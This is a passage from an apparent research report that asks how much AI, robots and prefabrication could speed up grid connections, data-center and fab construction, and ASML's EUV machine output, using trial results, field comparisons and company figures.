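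More than a year later, MISO still needed rule changes as well as software to clear its older interconnection applications. FERC approved the changes in November 2026. MISO said that without them, rounds of applications totaling about 125 gigawatts would have faced delays (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

In June 2026, the clean-energy trade group Advanced Energy United found no evidence yet that US grid operators were processing connection requests faster (Howland 2026, *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform*). The group may judge operators harshly because it represents companies that want faster connections. It may also be too early to tell, because most of the seven operators were still introducing major changes, according to Grid Strategies' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*.

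Plants that get through the studies still have to wait for other things. By October 2025, MISO had signed agreements with 404 projects, totaling 59.2 gigawatts, that weren't yet operating. Some of those were presumably under construction and on time. PJM lists about 54 gigawatts of projects that have finished its studies and says their progress now depends on permits, suppliers and financing. Advanced Energy United's *2026 Progress Report* (2026) calls delays after an agreement persistent and hard to explain from public information.

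### When savings in paperwork last

Whether an earlier agreement makes a plant open earlier depends largely on when the developer orders its equipment. Suppose the solar farm in the example needs a transformer that takes 30 months to arrive. If the developer ordered it on the first day, it will arrive in month 30 even if the study finishes three months early, so the time saved won't help. If the developer won't risk the money until it has an agreement, it can order the transformer three months earlier, and every later step moves up too. Faster paperwork therefore helps cautious developers most, because more of their later steps depend on it.

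AI can also save much more time than the work it replaces would have taken. Suppose a regulator takes 60 days to respond to each submission. If AI finds a missing document before the developer applies, correcting the mistake may take an hour but avoid a 60-day wait. HyperQ and Gordian both look for missing information, and MISO and Pearl Street run automatic checks for common errors in project data. Catching these problems early may be more valuable than drafting quickly, but the published results for these tools don't include how many rounds of correction they avoided.

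Errors on the building site can cause similar problems, which is why Exyte uses virtual commissioning. A crew that installs a pipe and a cable tray, then finds that the pipe runs through the tray, may have to remove one, order new parts and delay the next crews.

Mistakes by AI would have the opposite effect. If a developer had submitted the Idaho draft without noticing that it described cooling systems the reactor lacked, the regulator would have asked about them. One extra round of questions could take more time than the tool had saved. A draft that takes a day to write and a month to check may still be worthwhile, but a trial that measures only the writing time will exaggerate the benefit.

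AI could also lengthen the queues if it makes applications easier to write, because developers may then submit more of them, including for projects they are unlikely to build. About 2.5 terawatts of proposed US capacity was already waiting for connection studies in mid-2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Speeding interconnection through automation is a proven technology, says software executive* (2025). Larger deposits and caps like MISO's can discourage weak applications, but operators have to adopt those rules themselves.

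### What the trials can say about more capable AI

The mistakes in these trials are weak evidence about future systems. The Idaho researchers used a model that was already out of date, and Sinha Roy and colleagues found that newer models did better. The drafting benchmark used GPT-5, which is also no longer among the best. Today's systems could probably save more than 15 percent of drafting time, and AGI might do nearly all of the drafting.

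Even if AI drafted documents instantly, the three-year environmental review in the example would still take more than two years. MISO's agreements would still take 108 days if AI completed the studies instantly. To shorten these processes substantially, AI would also have to help with the negotiations, questions and decisions.

Dave's finding about routine exchanges suggests this could be possible for much of the licensing process. If most questions have easy answers, the time is spent waiting for a person to ask or answer them, and AI agents could do both within minutes. But the regulator would have to let an AI system ask questions and accept answers on its behalf. More capable AI might make regulators more willing to do that, but none of these trials tested whether they would.

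The trials also used AI for just one step of the existing procedure. A more capable system could look for ways to avoid steps, as xAI did when it chose its first site in Memphis, or for a design that needs fewer approvals. To test this, a developer would have to use AI when choosing the site and design, then measure the time until the facility runs.

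## Robots and prefabrication on building sites

Faster paperwork can let construction start sooner, but someone still has to dig trenches, drive piles and finish walls. Robots now do some of this work on commercial sites. Builders can also save time on site by having large parts of a facility made in a factory. In field comparisons so far, robots have usually cut the labor a task needs by more than the time it takes.

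### Pile driving at Hyperion

At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, robots are helping to build a solar plant for the data center. *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) reported that ten Built Robotics machines were driving nearly 1,000 piles a day. The piles are steel posts that hold up the solar panels. *Meta отправила в болота Луизианы 65-тонных роботов на постройку солнечной электростанции* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian summary of the same report, says each pile is about 4.3 meters long and weighs about 91 kilograms. It adds that the robots do more than half of the site's piling, including in the swampiest areas.

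Noah Ready-Campbell, the company's chief executive, described the usual method in an interview with theCUBE. A surveyor marks the spot for each pile with a colored marker, and the largest projects use more than 50 colors for different types of pile. One worker drives a forklift along the rows while two others slide the piles off. A two-person crew then lifts each pile and drives it into the ground. Workers then measure the piles and straighten any that are out of place.

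A robot combines most of these steps. Built Robotics buys ordinary excavators and adds sensors, software and a gripper. Its RPD 35 model also has baskets that hold almost 200 piles, according to pv magazine (2023). The machine uses survey data to find each location, picks up a pile and drives it to within a few millimeters of the planned position. People plan the robots' work, bring fuel and piles, and supervise.

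The figures for how much this helps vary widely. When Built Robotics launched the RPD 35 in 2023, it said the machine could work up to five times as fast as standard methods, and that two people could install 300 piles a day with it, compared with 100 for a conventional crew. The ten machines at Hyperion average about 100 piles a day each. Ready-Campbell says the company's robots tend to work in pairs, so each pair may install 200. The company estimates that a conventional crew would need three to four times as many workers to match the Hyperion robots. But a customer that timed the work on its own projects found that the robots installed only about twice as many piles per hour of labor.

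The customer's study is the best of this evidence because someone measured both methods, though the result comes from Ready-Campbell. The gain also depends on which crew the robot is compared with. Cadalyst reported that the contractor Mortenson needs only about half the usual workforce when it uses GPS to guide its pile drivers. A robot might save little labor compared with a crew like that.

Saving labor doesn't necessarily save time. By the 2023 figure, ten conventional crews could also drive 1,000 piles a day. The robots shorten the job when a contractor can't find ten crews, or when the machines work at night. According to ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects*, the solar contractor Blattner chose the robots partly because it was short of workers in remote places, and they can run 24 hours a day if necessary. But Ready-Campbell said Built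 Robotics has a large backlog because it can't buy enough of the right excavators.

The time saved by faster piling also depends on the crews that follow. Suppose one crew drives piles across a solar field, a second mounts frames, a third attaches panels and a fourth connects cables. Each crew after the first starts once the crew ahead has finished an eighth of the field. The table shows how long the whole job takes.

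| Time each crew needs for the whole field | Ordinary piling | Piling twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months for every crew | 11 months | 10.5 months |
| 8 months for piling, 4 months for each other crew | 9.5 months | 5.5 months |

Robots that double the speed of piling save only two weeks if all four crews work at the same pace, because the other three crews still need eight months each. The robots save four months if piling is the slowest job.

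Even a much faster solar plant probably wouldn't open the Hyperion data center sooner. Epoch AI assumes that the first phase will open when three gas turbines totaling 2,262 megawatts are finished, and its timeline doesn't include the solar plant. Meta has since ordered more gas power (Blum, 2026, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*). The robots also do a small part of the campus's construction work, which Louisiana Economic Development expects to support 7,500 jobs (*Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*).

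### Solar panels and excavation

Solar farms are among the easiest sites to automate because they consist of long rows of identical parts on open land. Built Robotics spent nearly seven years digging trenches with autonomous excavators before moving from general construction to solar farms, according to a Wired article quoted in Built Robotics' *Press*. Results from solar farms may therefore overstate what robots could do inside a fab.

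Robots now attach the panels as well. They have installed 100 megawatts at the Bellefield solar complex in California, according to Energy Central's *This friendly robot just installed 100 MW of solar power*. A robot places about one panel a minute, and crews working with the robots install up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate. At those rates, there would be two or three people for each robot. TechSpot says the complex will eventually exceed one gigawatt, so the robots have installed less than a tenth of its planned capacity.

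A one-gigawatt data center running only on solar power would need roughly five gigawatts of panels, or about 8.3 million panels of 600 watts each. If each robot placed one panel a minute for 5,000 hours a year, 28 robots could place them all in a year, provided that nothing interrupted the supply of panels and other crews had the frames ready.

More of these machines are reaching the market. Terabase Energy has finished field tests of its second automated system for building solar farms (Electrek, *A 24/7 solar farm-building robot just hit the market*). The contractor MasTec plans to use technology from the startup Gritt across its solar sites (Thibault, 2026, *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*).

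Robots have also begun to dig without an operator on infrastructure projects. Bedrock Robotics fits its autonomous system to existing excavators. Obando (2026) reported in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* that the contractors Sundt and Zachry were using it. Their use of the system shows that they trust it on real jobs, but not that the jobs finish sooner.

### Ten robots compared with ordinary crews

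Construction Executive's *Robotics Boost Construction Efficiency* (2025) cites a study in which graduate students from Stanford University and the University of Lima compared ten construction robots with conventional methods on 12 projects in Europe, Asia, South America and the United States. The students used plans, measurements and cost data from the contractors and robot companies. The contractors also supplied figures for how long the work would take without robots.

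Eight of the ten robots shortened their task, one made no difference and one lengthened it. On average, tasks went 2.3 times as fast, but the median was 1.4. The average is higher mainly because one robot, which marks positions on the ground for builders, was 10.3 times as fast as two workers with surveying equipment. The other nine robots averaged about 1.4.

| Task | Time with the robot | Other effects |
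|---|---|---|
| Marking 600 positions on the ground | 5.5 hours instead of 57 | More accurate marks |
| Finishing drywall | Half as long | More wasted material |
| Drilling 10,000 holes in concrete ceilings | 20 percent less | 437 hours of labor instead of 1,840 |
| Inspecting a warehouse roof | 20 minutes instead of 8 hours | Inspection and repairs together were 1.6 times as fast |
| Lifting scaffolding parts | 78 percent longer for the same load | 4 workers instead of 10 |
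| Moving materials inside a building | 50 percent longer for the same load | Robots also worked at night |

A large gain on one task can shrink over the whole job. The drone inspected the roof 24 times as fast as a person, but workers still had to do the repairs. The drilling robot could drill 500 holes a day, compared with 300 for three crews combined. That speed alone would cut the drilling from 33 days to 20, but the estimated schedule fell by only 20 percent. The robot did save about three quarters of the labor.

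The drywall robot saved time by spraying on the joint compound, the paste that covers the seams between boards, with a technique that shortens drying. This suggests that AI could speed up construction by finding better materials and methods as well as by replacing workers. Better design can also make a robot unnecessary. The drilling project's contractor often casts anchors into the concrete, which leaves only about 5 percent of the holes to drill but requires a well-coordinated digital model of the building.

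These results probably overstate the robots' performance in some ways. The companies supplied much of the data, and some comparisons assumed larger jobs than the actual projects. For example, the project used to test the marking robot had only 267 positions. But the robots are several years old, and newer ones may be considerably better.

The comparison also measured individual tasks, and a building can finish late even if a robot speeds up one task. As an optimistic case, suppose robots made all of a fab's construction 1.4 times as fast. In the 60-month example from the beginning of this report, construction would fall from 24 months to about 17, and the whole project would take about 53 months.

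Later work has not yet produced a comparable set of results. *Assessment of Traditional and Robotic Approaches to Interior Construction Layout* (Caputo, Ammar and Johnson, 2024) points out that there are no standard criteria for judging how robots affect a project. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Driving Dumper using a Robot Evaluation Framework* (Bernhard, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Stanford method to assess a driverless vehicle that carries loose material, and notes that the industry still has little experience with such machines.

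### Why a faster robot may not speed up the site

A robot often has to wait for people. One of the ten robots ties the steel bars that reinforce concrete, and it can work only after ironworkers have laid the bars. On a bridge in Louisiana, the contractor had scheduled a week for each span, so the robot would have had work on only one or two days a week. To finish the bridge sooner, the contractor would also have had to speed up the ironworkers and the concrete crew.

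Moving a robot around a site also takes time. *A Decision Framework for Early-Stage Construction Robotics Deployment* (2026) describes ten US projects on which the company Raise used a robot to install brackets for the outer walls of buildings. The paper comes from the company's side, but it is unusually open about what went wrong. On the first project, the robot was too tall for the construction elevator until the crew folded its arm by hand. On the tenth, a box truck replaced the usual flatbed but had too little headroom, and finding another truck took two hours.

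A poor digital model caused a longer delay on one project. Raise's robot uses the contractor's 3D model to find where the brackets go, and this model had overlapping shapes and missing information. Work started two days late while the contractor fixed it. Human installers can often work around a bad drawing. AI that could spot and correct such errors might therefore save more time than a faster robot arm.

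The robot also has to hold its position on an uneven floor. If its base tilts by one degree, a tool at the end of a 1.27-meter arm moves by about 22 millimeters, too much for a bracket that must be placed within a few millimeters of its target. Raise added stabilizing legs, an outside reference for the robot's position and software that corrects errors in the arm. Average errors were within the required range, at 1.7 millimeters in one direction and 0.3 in the other.

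Raise expects a new set of wheels to cut the driving time for each move from 130 seconds to 42. Because the robot moves hundreds or thousands of times on a large building, this would save 6 to 24 hours per project. That saving is useful to the company but small for a building that takes a year or more.

The need for supervision also limits the savings. Most of the ten robots in the earlier comparison needed an operator nearby. If one person could oversee ten robots, a contractor with few workers could run many more at once. More capable AI could make that possible, even without better hardware, by handling the problems that now require a person.

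Robots could save the most time where labor is the constraint. In a 2026 industry survey cited by Construction Executive, 42 percent of respondents said that worker shortages at their own firms or their subcontractors had delayed projects. The survey doesn't show how long those delays were or whether the missing workers did jobs that robots can do. Robots that install piles, for example, wouldn't ease a shortage of electricians.

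Coordinating the robots is another problem. The research review *On-site autonomous construction robots* concluded that fully autonomous building would require much more work on getting specialized robots to cooperate. It predates today's AI systems, which may be better at such planning, but a site would still need robots for every task in the chain.

### General-purpose robots

A general-purpose robot could avoid some of these handovers by doing several trades' work, but most successful construction robots are still specialized. Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, reported that small machines for repetitive tasks had done best for years, but that this was beginning to change as the technology improved and investors backed larger autonomous machines.

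The general-purpose robots already on building sites mainly collect information. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot can climb stairs, open doors and scan a building to compare it with the plans. In the Stanford comparison, it saved no time on a single scan of two cluttered floors, because someone first had to walk it through more than 50 rooms. It would do better on weekly scans of the same rooms, because it could then repeat the route by itself.

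Humanoid robots could in principle use the same ladders and tools as people, but they can't yet do much useful work. A robot that can carry a box across a warehouse may still be far from ready to install pipes in a crowded ceiling, where it has to reach around other equipment and adjust to small differences between the building and its plans.

### Building parts in a factory

Prefabrication saves time on site by moving work to a factory. Workers there can assemble a module, such as a room full of electrical equipment, while crews at the site are still pouring the foundations. When the module arrives, the crews only have to set it in place and connect it. Factory work can continue in bad weather, and factory robots don't have to find their way around a building site.

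Flex, which sells data center equipment, says modules can speed up data center construction by 30 percent (Martucci, 2026, *Modular approach can speed data center construction by 30%*). That would save four or five months on an 18-month project. A Flex executive said modules could also help with labor shortages and long waits for electrical equipment. But a module factory needs transformers and switchgear too, so modules shorten the waits only if the factory orders this equipment earlier or keeps it in stock.

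Flex has an interest in the claim, and independent figures are a reason for caution. According to Goldman Sachs, factory-built homes made up about a third of new US housing at their peak in the 1960s and 1970s, but now make up 5 percent. If prefabrication had reliable advantages in housing, builders would probably use it more. Data centers may suit it better, because a few large companies order many similar buildings and care a lot about speed.

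Modules can also cause delays. Late and faulty modules helped delay the two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant, which used a design meant for modular construction. A factory mistake can affect every copy of a module, and crews at the site may have nothing to install until the factory fixes it.

Automating the factory doesn't guarantee a gain either. Raise's paper describes a glass-wall manufacturer that replaced three workstations with an advanced cutting machine. Metal shavings blocked its sensors, and it stood idle about half the time, while neighboring stations ran about 90 percent of the time. The machine was faster than the old stations when it worked, but its breakdowns disrupted the whole production line.

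Some companies combine robots with prefabrication. Charge Robotics sets up a portable factory at a solar farm, where machines assemble 40-foot sections of panels and frames. The system automates all the mechanical installation except the piles. MIT News reported that Charge and SOLV Energy, a large US installer, had built a solar farm with a prototype. Terabase uses a similar approach. The US Department of Energy's *Putting Solar Energy Installation on Autopilot* (2023) describes Terabase's earlier system, in which rovers carried panels to and from a factory in the field.

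AI could make prefabrication more useful by redesigning buildings around parts that robots can make and join. It could also check that modules from different suppliers fit together before anyone builds them. In a fab, prefabrication would save a large share of the site work only if the modules included much of the piping and wiring inside the clean room.

### Why construction productivity has stagnated

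US construction's long decline in productivity is a reason to doubt that new machines will quickly speed up building. According to Goldman Sachs, labor productivity, the amount produced per hour of work, has fallen by an average of 0.6 percent a year in US construction since 1965, while in the wider economy it has risen by about 1.6 percent a year. Over six decades, that amounts to a fall of about 30 percent in construction and a rise of more than 150 percent elsewhere.

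The problem appears in more than one data set and country. *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Choi and Lee, 2026) cites work by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, who found a long decline in output per US construction worker and called it a "strange and awful path". Choi and Lee also looked at how much builders produce from their labor, equipment and materials combined. Falling productivity by this measure explains about half of the rise in the relative price of US construction between 1996 and 2020. Choi and Lee found similar weakness in Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany and France.

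These figures are only indirect evidence about build times, because a contractor can finish sooner by hiring twice as many workers, even though that may lower productivity. xAI's first data center opened in four months with ordinary crews. But to multiply construction output, robots will have to reverse a trend that continued despite computers, better tools and digital design.

Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, attributes part of the trend to a lack of innovation. Bulldozers, concrete mixers and cranes have been available since the 1950s, and most changes since then have been small. Machines' share of construction costs rose from 4 percent in 1948 to 12 percent in 1968, then fell to 10 percent in the 1970s and stayed there. On this view, builders have had few new machines to try. Construction robots would change that, and AI could help engineers develop them faster.

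Regulation may have canceled out much of the progress in construction. Peng estimates that new technology has added 0.8 percentage points a year to US construction productivity since 1965, while stricter land-use rules have taken away about 0.7. Approval delays reduced productivity the most, followed by limits on the size and height of buildings. AI can help developers find sites that comply with these rules, but only governments can relax them. The estimate is for housing regulation, so it may not apply to a data center in an industrial zone.

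Another explanation is that many construction companies are small. A company that builds a few houses a year can't spread the cost of a robot over many projects, and may not have anyone who knows how to use it. Land-use rules can make this worse by keeping projects small and making it harder for new developers to compete. AI might help small companies by planning the robot's work and training its operator. They can also rent robots instead of buying them. In the Stanford comparison, the ground-marking robot rented for $4,500 a month and the bar-tying robot for $3,600 a week. Company size is a less convincing explanation for the largest data centers and fabs, whose builders already employ thousands of people.

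Finally, the statistics may understate what builders produce. If new buildings are better than old ones and statisticians miss the improvement, they count some of the extra cost as inflation. Peng estimates that correcting for such errors would reduce the average decline from 1990 to 2024 from 1.0 percent a year to 0.3 percent. Choi and Lee cite Garcia and Molloy (2025), who put the error from unmeasured quality at between almost nothing and about half a percentage point a year. With either correction, the record would look better but would still lack the steady growth seen in the rest of the economy.

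## Chip fabs: evidence from inside the industry

Robots and prefabrication could shorten the construction of a fab, but crews then have to install the tools, and engineers have to adjust them until most of the chips work. The time these steps take depends largely on how fast suppliers deliver equipment and how long wafers take to go through the process, so extra workers on site would help less than they do during construction.

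### From a finished building to working chips

An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States describes these steps in an online essay about how much AI could speed them up. First, the clean room has to meet its standard. A single speck of dust can ruin a chip, so each cubic foot of air may contain at most 10 or 100 particles of half a micron or larger, depending on the room's grade. Reaching that level takes time even when the filters work perfectly.

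Crews then install hundreds of tools and connect them to power, gases, chemicals and water. The EUV machines are especially slow to install. ASML assembles and tests each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer on many planes, then rebuilds and retests it there. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that this takes many months.

Next comes qualification, in which engineers show that each tool, and then the whole sequence of tools, produces results within the required limits. Some faults appear only after a machine has run for weeks. The Samsung engineer gives these times:

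| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for an EUV machine after ordering it | 12–18 months |
| Assembling an EUV machine | 4–5 months |
| Assembling it and setting it up in the fab | 7–9 months |
| Running new equipment to reveal slow-developing faults | Weeks to months |
| Sending a wafer through the whole process | Up to several months |
| Raising the yield of a new leading-edge process | 1–2 years |

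The steps overlap, so adding up their times doesn't give the total time. The assembly times are rough, because the engineer combined several sources that disagreed and checked them against personal experience.

The yield ramp takes longest because a wafer goes through thousands of steps that affect one another. A small change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Defects can also come from contamination, a tool that has drifted out of adjustment or a difference in materials. Some defects appear only when the fab processes a thousand wafers a day. Engineers therefore run wafers, look for the causes of any defects, change the settings and run more wafers.

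AI can speed up the analysis, but wafers still need time to go through the fab. A ramp with four rounds, each with three months of processing and one month of analysis, would take 16 months. If AI made the analysis instant, the ramp would still take 12 months. If AI also chose better experiments and only two rounds were needed, the ramp would take six months. AI would therefore save the most time by reducing the number of rounds. Real fabs start new wafers every day, so their rounds overlap and the savings would differ.

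An accurate simulation could replace some rounds. The engineer doubts that this will work, because today's physical models don't capture all the interactions between steps, and nobody can simulate an undiscovered type of defect. But even a simulation that only ruled out the worst settings would help, because engineers would waste fewer wafers on them.

Companies can also avoid much of the ramp by copying a process that already works, as TSMC did in Arizona. The engineer's estimate of one to two years applies to fabs that introduce a new process. If AI raised demand for chips so much that companies built many copies of existing fabs, staff at most of those fabs would have less to learn.

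Fabs already use AI to look for the causes of defects, which is part of an engineer's job. The toolmaker ASML (2025) said that a partnership with the French company Mistral AI would let it build AI into all its products, to make its machines more productive and raise its customers' yields. This goal doesn't show how many months AI can take off a yield ramp. Chipmakers could measure that, but they have strong commercial reasons to keep their yields secret.

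### One engineer's estimate

The Samsung engineer imagines an AGI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The industry association SEMI projects that leading-edge chip capacity will grow by 14 percent a year. The engineer estimates that AGI would raise this to about 17 to 18 percent over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots arrived at the same time. At those rates, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. Total chip capacity would grow by 8.4 to 9.1 percent a year instead of 7 percent.

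Both estimates assume that AGI makes growth 20 to 30 percent faster, a figure the engineer calls a guess. The engineer didn't calculate it, but based it on more than three years of work in fabs and on reading about how long fabs take to expand. The engineer is 70 to 80 percent confident about what the bottlenecks are and much less confident about what AGI could do. An AI model did much of the research for the essay, though the engineer says they checked its sources.

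The engineer expects AGI to help a great deal with design, logistics and yield analysis. It could do some engineering work a hundred to a thousand times as fast and train technicians more quickly. Better planning might take three to six months off construction, or 8 to 16 percent for a US fab that takes 38 months to construct.

Other steps would remain slow. ASML and its suppliers can't quickly build many more EUV machines, and wafers still take time to go through the fab. Concrete usually needs about a month to reach full strength, and better planning can't speed up the chemical reaction that hardens it.

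The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little, because leading fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repair. Specialized machines move and process wafers more reliably than a humanoid could, and with less risk of contamination. A humanoid that fitted the wrong seal in an expensive machine could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test the robots for months before relying on them. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1 percent.

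The engineer also thinks human technicians are easy enough to train. Introductory courses take 8 to 10 weeks and a full qualification takes about two years. McKinsey estimates that the industry will lack 90,000 skilled technicians, but companies and governments can reduce that shortage by spending more on training.

This argument is stronger for running a fab than for building one. A shortage of skilled workers can delay construction even if people can learn the skill in two years, as a shortage of experienced installers did at TSMC's first Arizona fab. AI could help by guiding less experienced crews, and robots could help if they were good enough to make the connections.

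The estimate covers only two to three years, which also makes the effect of AGI look small. A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years from the decision to build, so no fab that AGI planned from the start would open in that time. AGI could only help finish fabs already under construction, upgrade older ones and improve yields. The estimate therefore doesn't show how fast capacity could grow five or ten years after AGI.

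Capacity figures also measure wafers rather than working chips. A fab that raised its yield from 70 to 90 percent would make 29 percent more working chips from the same number of wafers, without new tools. This would be a one-time gain, and mature fabs have less room for it.

The engineer lists five developments that would show the estimate is too low:

- AI predicts yield accurately without test wafers.
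- ASML goes from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, despite its suppliers' limits.
- Concrete reaches full strength in hours instead of weeks.
- Someone finds a way to print fine patterns without EUV and can quickly manufacture the machines for it.
- Automation turns out to have removed the need for physical trials in some other complex industry, such as aerospace or pharmaceuticals.

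Faster concrete would matter least, since it could save only a few weeks at each stage. ASML's output matters much more, and the company's recent expansion gives some evidence of how quickly that output can grow.

### What goes into an EUV machine

The engineer's essay gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines per year in some places and per quarter in others. The yearly figure is right, since ASML (2026) puts its capacity for all of 2026 at around 65 low-NA machines, the standard type. ASML makes far fewer of the newer High-NA machines, which print finer patterns. Reuters' *ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026) puts the price of a High-NA machine at about $400 million, twice that of the original EUV machines.

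Dylan Patel has estimated how many EUV machines AI needs. Chips for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems, including their memory, require about two million EUV passes. In each pass, a machine prints one layer on one wafer. A machine makes about 75 passes an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so the number of machines that must work for a year is

2,000,000 / (75 × 0.9 × 8,760) ≈ 3.4

He rounds this to three and a half. By that estimate, the 65 machines ASML makes this year could print enough chips for about 19 gigawatts of data centers every year, if they printed nothing else.

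An EUV machine has four main parts. The light source fires a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, which give off extreme-ultraviolet light. Mirrors guide the light because glass lenses would absorb it. One moving stage holds the mask, a stencil of the chip's pattern, and another holds the wafer. The stages have to move very fast and still line up each layer with the one below to within a few nanometers.

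Most of these parts have only one supplier. TRUMPF, a German company, makes the laser for the light source and planned to deliver the first of a more powerful generation in 2026. Carl Zeiss SMT, also German, makes the mirrors. ASML warns in its annual report that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss couldn't produce for a prolonged period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*.

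Saville (2026), in *Turtles All the Way Down*, follows the supply chain further back. He runs a company that sells AI for machining metal, so he knows the field but benefits if it looks important. The frames that hold the mirrors in a High-NA machine start as two 20-tonne blocks of aluminum. Cutting each block takes machine tools 1,300 hours, or 54 days without a break, but a company with more machine tools can make more frames at once.

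Mirrors are harder. Their surfaces may deviate from the correct shape by an average of about 50 picometers, a quarter of the width of a silicon atom. After grinding a mirror, Zeiss removes tiny amounts of material with an ion beam, measures the surface and corrects it again. Saville says this takes 10 to 50 rounds of several days each, because each correction creates small new errors.

The blanks for the mirrors are slow to make too. They have to keep their shape when the temperature changes, and only two materials do this well enough, one made by Schott in Germany and the other by Corning in New York. Schott's material has to spend months in a furnace while crystals form inside it. Two small German companies make the ion-beam machines, and an American one makes the instruments that measure the mirrors.

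Saville also estimates that only a few thousand people in the world can do such precise work, and that each needs 10 to 14 years of education and practice. He concludes that no amount of money could change these limits soon enough to matter for AI.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the time it takes to make one mirror. Each mirror's corrections have to be done one after another, but Zeiss can work on many mirrors at once. The slow physical processes set the delay before an extra mirror is ready, while the number of furnaces, polishing machines and skilled workers determines how many mirrors Zeiss can finish each year. The table separates the delay from the yearly output.

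| Step | Time for one unit | What limits yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a High-NA frame block | 54 days | Machine tools and factory space |
| Making a mirror blank | Months in a furnace | Number of furnaces |
| Polishing a mirror | Months | Ion-beam machines, measuring instruments and specialists |
| Assembling the machine | 4–5 months | Clean-room space, parts and trained teams |
| Setting it up in a fab | 3–4 months | Trained teams and finished clean rooms |

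Of these limits on yearly output, the number of specialists looks the hardest to change with money alone. AI might help by choosing corrections that finish a mirror in fewer rounds, or by guiding newer workers through decisions that now take decades of experience. Nobody has shown how much of that skill an AI system could learn, since much of it comes from handling the equipment and may not be written down.

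The other limits mostly reflect past investment. Companies have as many furnaces and polishing machines as they predicted several years ago that they would need. Robots could help these companies build new factories, which are simpler buildings than fabs, but the factories would still need specialized equipment.

### How fast ASML is expanding

ASML plans to increase its low-NA capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 machines. In July 2026 it said it was also studying another 30 percent increase for 2028, to about 110. The company expects to do all this in its existing clean rooms by using the space better, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July earnings call.

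Faster assembly could increase ASML's output. If ASML makes 65 machines a year and each takes four to five months to assemble, about 24 are in assembly at any time. If the clean rooms are full, making 110 a year means either fitting more machines into the space or assembling each one in about 40 percent less time. AI might help shorten assembly by quickly finding the cause of a failed test.

Each new machine can also process more wafers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said on the July call that the company will ship 30 percent more machines in 2027 than in 2026, and that they will add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines. ASML also sells upgrades that make older machines faster.

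ASML's plans already exceed an expert forecast. In March 2026, Dylan Patel expected the company to make about 80 machines in 2027 and only slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively. Four months later, ASML was planning to make 85 in 2027 and considering 110 for 2028.

His own account of the bottleneck may explain why the forecast was too low. He said the companies in the supply chain had not tried to expand quickly, because they didn't believe demand would grow as much as AI developers expected. Each company planned for somewhat less than its customers wanted, and the shortfall grew at every step back along the chain. Once chipmakers began placing orders years in advance, ASML had a reason to expand faster.

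Something similar happened with ASML's immersion machines, an older type that prints the less demanding layers of a chip. In 2025 ASML underestimated demand for them and told Zeiss to prepare for far too few, so output was low in the first half of 2026. ASML and its suppliers then sped up production and expected to largely make up for the low output by the end of the year, finishing at about 130 machines, the same as in 2025.

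Demand for ASML's machines is still growing faster than supply. In April, ASML's chief executive promised to avoid holding back the industry "by all possible means" (van Gerven, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, 2026). In July the company said its planned capacity would meet demand, but by October it expected to fall short in both 2027 and 2028 and was looking for ways to expand by more than 30 percent in 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers had asked about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030.

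*ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a report that ASML plans to charge more for its equipment despite resistance from TSMC, its largest customer. Higher prices could pay for more capacity, but suppliers would need time to build it.

Zeiss says it can expand too. *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the company is adding production capacity at a second site and could grow further if necessary. It also notes that EUV mirrors take months to make and are hard to produce in larger numbers, and that Zeiss has held back ASML before. ASML's purchases from Zeiss rose by about a third, from €3.33 billion in 2023 to €4.41 billion in 2025. That increase includes price changes and other types of optics, so it is only a rough guide to how many more mirrors Zeiss made.

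Eventually, the existing buildings won't be enough. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on September 8, 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026) reported that Zeiss moved into a new office building in July 2026, about four years after breaking ground on its site expansion. If ASML's campus took as long, it would open in 2030. Faster construction could therefore bring more EUV machines, but only after the new factory had hired people and ramped up production.

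We can compare ASML's plans with the Samsung engineer's estimate. Dylan Patel said 250 to 300 EUV machines were already in use. The table starts from the midpoint, 275, and adds the low-NA machines ASML plans to make. It doesn't count high-NA machines or subtract machines that fabs retire.

| Year | New machines | Machines at year's end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24 percent |
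| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25 percent |
| 2028 (under study in July) | 110 | 535 | 26 percent |

The number of EUV machines would grow by about 25 percent a year without AGI, faster than the 17 to 18 percent annual growth in capacity that the engineer expected with AGI. Machine numbers and capacity can grow at different rates. Newer chips need more EUV layers, so a given number of machines can finish fewer wafers, and many of the machines go to makers of memory chips. Newer machines are also faster, so each can process more wafers. Still, the comparison suggests that EUV supply alone needn't keep growth as low as the engineer estimated.

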